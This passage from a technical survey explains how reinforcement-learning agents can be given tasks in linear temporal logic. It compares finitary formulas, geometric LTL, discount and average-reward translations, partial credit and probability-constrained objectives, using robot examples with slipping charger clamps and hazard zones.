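A deadline alone does not make a response task finitary. "Always charge within 50 steps of a warning" is not finitary because a warning may come at any later time, so the designer also has to limit the length of the run.

The theorem is about guarantees that hold in every environment, so trained agents can still reach high success rates in particular ones. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing learning algorithms on a pair of environments like the two plants, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.001. The number of samples needed to learn a good policy in 90 per cent of runs rose steeply as p fell. Someone who trains an agent in a new environment usually doesn't know p, so they can't tell whether they have trained it for long enough.

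### Knowing a lower bound on the probabilities

A designer who knows, for example, that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01 can get a guarantee for the unbounded formulas too. In that case, a clamp either never slips or slips at least once in a hundred steps on average. A clamp that can slip has less than a 1 per cent chance of holding for 459 trials in a row, so holding that long is good evidence that it never slips.

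Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that takes such a minimum probability as input. Another, by Fu and Topcu, instead requires the time the environment takes to settle into a steady state. These bounds are easy to supply for a simulated game whose rules are known. For a physical robot they are mostly guesses, and a cautious guess of one in a million raises the 459 trials to about 4.6 million.

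Ashok and colleagues (2019) offer a weaker, best-effort guarantee. Their algorithm trains for a fixed time and then reports how far its policy may be from the best one. The reported gap can be 1, which guarantees nothing.

### Geometric LTL

Littman and colleagues change the formulas instead. In their geometric LTL (GLTL), each temporal operator lasts for a random length of time, expiring at each step with probability 1 − μ. "Always" (G_μ) succeeds if its condition holds until the operator expires. "Eventually" (F_μ) fails if the operator expires before its condition holds.

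For the clamps, let x be the probability of satisfying G_μ c from a step at which the robot is at the charger. With probability 1 − μ the operator expires and the robot has succeeded. Otherwise the clamp has to hold for another step, after which the situation is the same as before:

x = (1 − μ) + μpx, so x = (1 − μ) / (1 − μp)

| Chance that the clamp holds, p | G c | G_μ c, μ = 0.9 | G_μ c, μ = 0.99 |
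|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.999999 | 0 | 0.99999 | 0.9999 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.917 | 0.503 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.526 | 0.092 |

The result no longer jumps from 1 to 0. At μ = 0.9, an error of 0.001 in the estimate of p changes it by at most about 0.009. The paper prints the expression as (1 − μ) / (1 − μ + p), which would equal only 0.09 for a perfect clamp. The paper's argument still holds, because the correct expression also changes smoothly with p.

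GLTL handles the first example too. The short cut always violates ¬h U_μ a and the ledge sometimes satisfies it, so the ledge is better for every p below 1. (The paper's text names the wrong action at this point.)

To train an agent, a program turns the formula into a small MDP whose states record progress and whose transitions include the random expiry. It then combines this with the environment and pays a reward of 1 for success. In one test, an agent had to reach a red cell without touching blue, and then reach a green cell:

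(¬blue U_μ red) ∧ F_μ(red ∧ F_μ green)

A row of blue cells partly separated red from green. Under the best policy, the agent went around the blue cells to reach red and then straight through them to green, because the prohibition on blue ends once it reaches red. The environment's 25 states became 98 in the combined MDP.

GLTL gives up the original meaning of "always" and "eventually". At μ = 0.9, an operator lasts ten steps on average, so a robot that satisfies G_μ ¬h may enter the hazard zone soon afterwards. The designer can raise μ, but the results then move back towards the jump, as the last column of the table shows. F_μ also favours speed, as discounting does. With μ = 0.9 and a gate that opens one time in ten, F_μ a favours the side door that traps the robot in a tenth of runs. A designer with an impatient customer may want this preference, but F a doesn't express it.

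Yang and colleagues leave a proof of how well agents can learn GLTL and similar languages to future work.

### Discounting only some steps, and averaging

Other methods keep the original formula and approximate it with rewards. Bozkurt and colleagues, in a 2020 paper, use two discount factors. In each accepting state of the automaton, the agent earns 1 − γ₁ and the discount factor is γ₁. In all other states, it earns nothing and the discount factor is closer to 1. A variant applies no discount outside accepting states, so waiting at the gate does not reduce the return, and the gate is the better choice however slowly it opens.

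The variant can still favour the wrong policy on a progress formula. For GF a, an agent that visits a exactly n times earns 1 − γ₁ⁿ in total. With γ₁ = 0.9, a robot that visits a ten times and then stops earns 0.65, although it never satisfies the formula. A robot that is equally likely to patrol for ever or never start satisfies the formula with probability ½, but earns only 0.5 on average. Raising γ₁ to 0.95 corrects this case, but a robot that stops after 20 visits would again earn more. Alur and colleagues explain that for each environment, some discount factor is high enough, but how high depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

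Average reward avoids discounting. If the robot earns 1 at every step after its first visit to a, its long-run average reward is 1 if it reaches a and 0 otherwise, so the expected average equals the satisfaction probability of F a. For G ¬h, the robot earns 1 at every step until it enters the hazard zone. Alur and colleagues prove that these translations are exact in every environment.

Alur and colleagues also prove that no reward machine that works from the labels alone does the same for GF a. If the machine gives a reward of 1 for each step at a, a robot that is certain to return every 100 steps averages only 0.01, while a robot that stays at a forever with probability 0.9, and otherwise never gets there, averages 0.9. The machine could keep giving this reward for 100 steps after each visit, but then a robot that returns every 10,000 steps would average 0.01. They left open whether a machine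 designed for one particular set of states and labels would work.

Averaging doesn't make learning easier either. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step at the charger and can't return if the clamp slips. Its average reward is 1 if the clamp never slips and 0 if it ever does. Because of this jump, an agent that learns from average reward again needs extra assumptions for a guarantee.

Shao (2025) argues in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that earlier methods with proofs of optimality are impractical because users can't tell how to set the key parameters and training takes too many samples. The thesis presents a provably optimal algorithm that needs fewer samples. However, Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can bound the number of samples for these formulas in every environment.

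### All or nothing

The jump from 1 to 0 is also a problem for a designer who knows every probability. Suppose one clamp slips every second step on average and the other once a century. The probability of satisfying G c is 0 with either clamp, so an agent that maximises this probability has no reason to choose the better one. Whenever the best possible probability is 0, every policy is optimal. Likewise, if the robot must visit ten checkpoints and a wall blocks the last, visiting nine is no better than never leaving its corridor.

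Several proposals give credit for partial success. De Alfaro and colleagues, and later Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, developed discounted temporal logics, in which a formula has a higher value if the agent fulfils it sooner. GLTL has a similar effect and would favour the better clamp. Signal temporal logic and AgentLTL also use scores that give partial credit.

Any such score lets success on one requirement make up for failure on another. If each checkpoint adds 1 and a visit to the hazard zone subtracts 3, a robot scores higher by crossing the zone to reach four more checkpoints. Littman and colleagues think rewards work best when the designer can measure every outcome in one unit, such as time, money or energy. They doubt that anyone can assign a meaningful value to "scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork". It is therefore safer to give partial credit within a single requirement, such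 as for the number of checkpoints visited, than to let checkpoints offset collisions.

### Maximising reward subject to a formula

A designer can also use both, with a formula for what the agent must do and a reward for how well it does it. Suppose the robot has three routes to a, and ¬h U a has these satisfaction probabilities:

| Route | Satisfaction probability | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Outer | 0.99 | 60 |
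| Middle | 0.95 | 30 |
| Inner | 0.80 | 10 |

The formula alone selects the outer route, and a reward for speed alone selects the inner one. A designer who instead asks for the fastest policy that satisfies the formula with probability at least 0.9 gets the middle of the three routes.

But a policy may also choose at random. If the robot takes the inner route in a third of runs and the middle one in the rest, its satisfaction probability is exactly 0.9 and its average is 23 steps. This policy meets the requirement and is faster on average than always taking the middle route, but a third of its runs carry a one-in-five chance of a violation. A designer who objects to this has to limit the risk for each route or run, not only the average risk.

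Neither a formula nor a reward alone can express a threshold like this. Subramani and colleagues prove that no score assigned to individual runs can express "at least this probable, and beyond that it doesn't matter". If one kind of run scores higher than the others, making it more probable always raises the expected score. An LTL formula is one such score, with only the values 0 and 1.

Another option is strict priority, which maximises the satisfaction probability first and uses speed only to break ties. Subramani and colleagues show that some priority orders of this kind cannot be reduced to a single number for each policy, so no penalty, however large, reproduces them exactly. Strict priority can also be wasteful. Here it selects the outer route, and it would select a 10,000-step route even if that raised the probability only from 0.99 to 0.990001.

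The designer could also give a bonus for satisfying the formula and subtract one point per step. The middle route then has the highest expected score if the bonus is between about 133 and 750. This reward is simple to train with, but the range of suitable bonuses depends on the routes, just as the penalty in the first example depended on p.

Some systems, such as ACQL and Agent-C, instead block individual actions that would violate the formula. This works for safety formulas but cannot enforce F a or G(low → F c), because no single action violates them.

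A constraint on an unbounded formula is also as hard to learn as the formula itself. With the two clamps, no finite number of trials can establish that G c has a probability of at least 0.9. The constraint becomes finitary if the designer requires only that the robot stay at the charger for a shift of 1,000 steps with that probability. A clamp then meets it if it slips less than about once in 9,500 steps, and the robot can test this.
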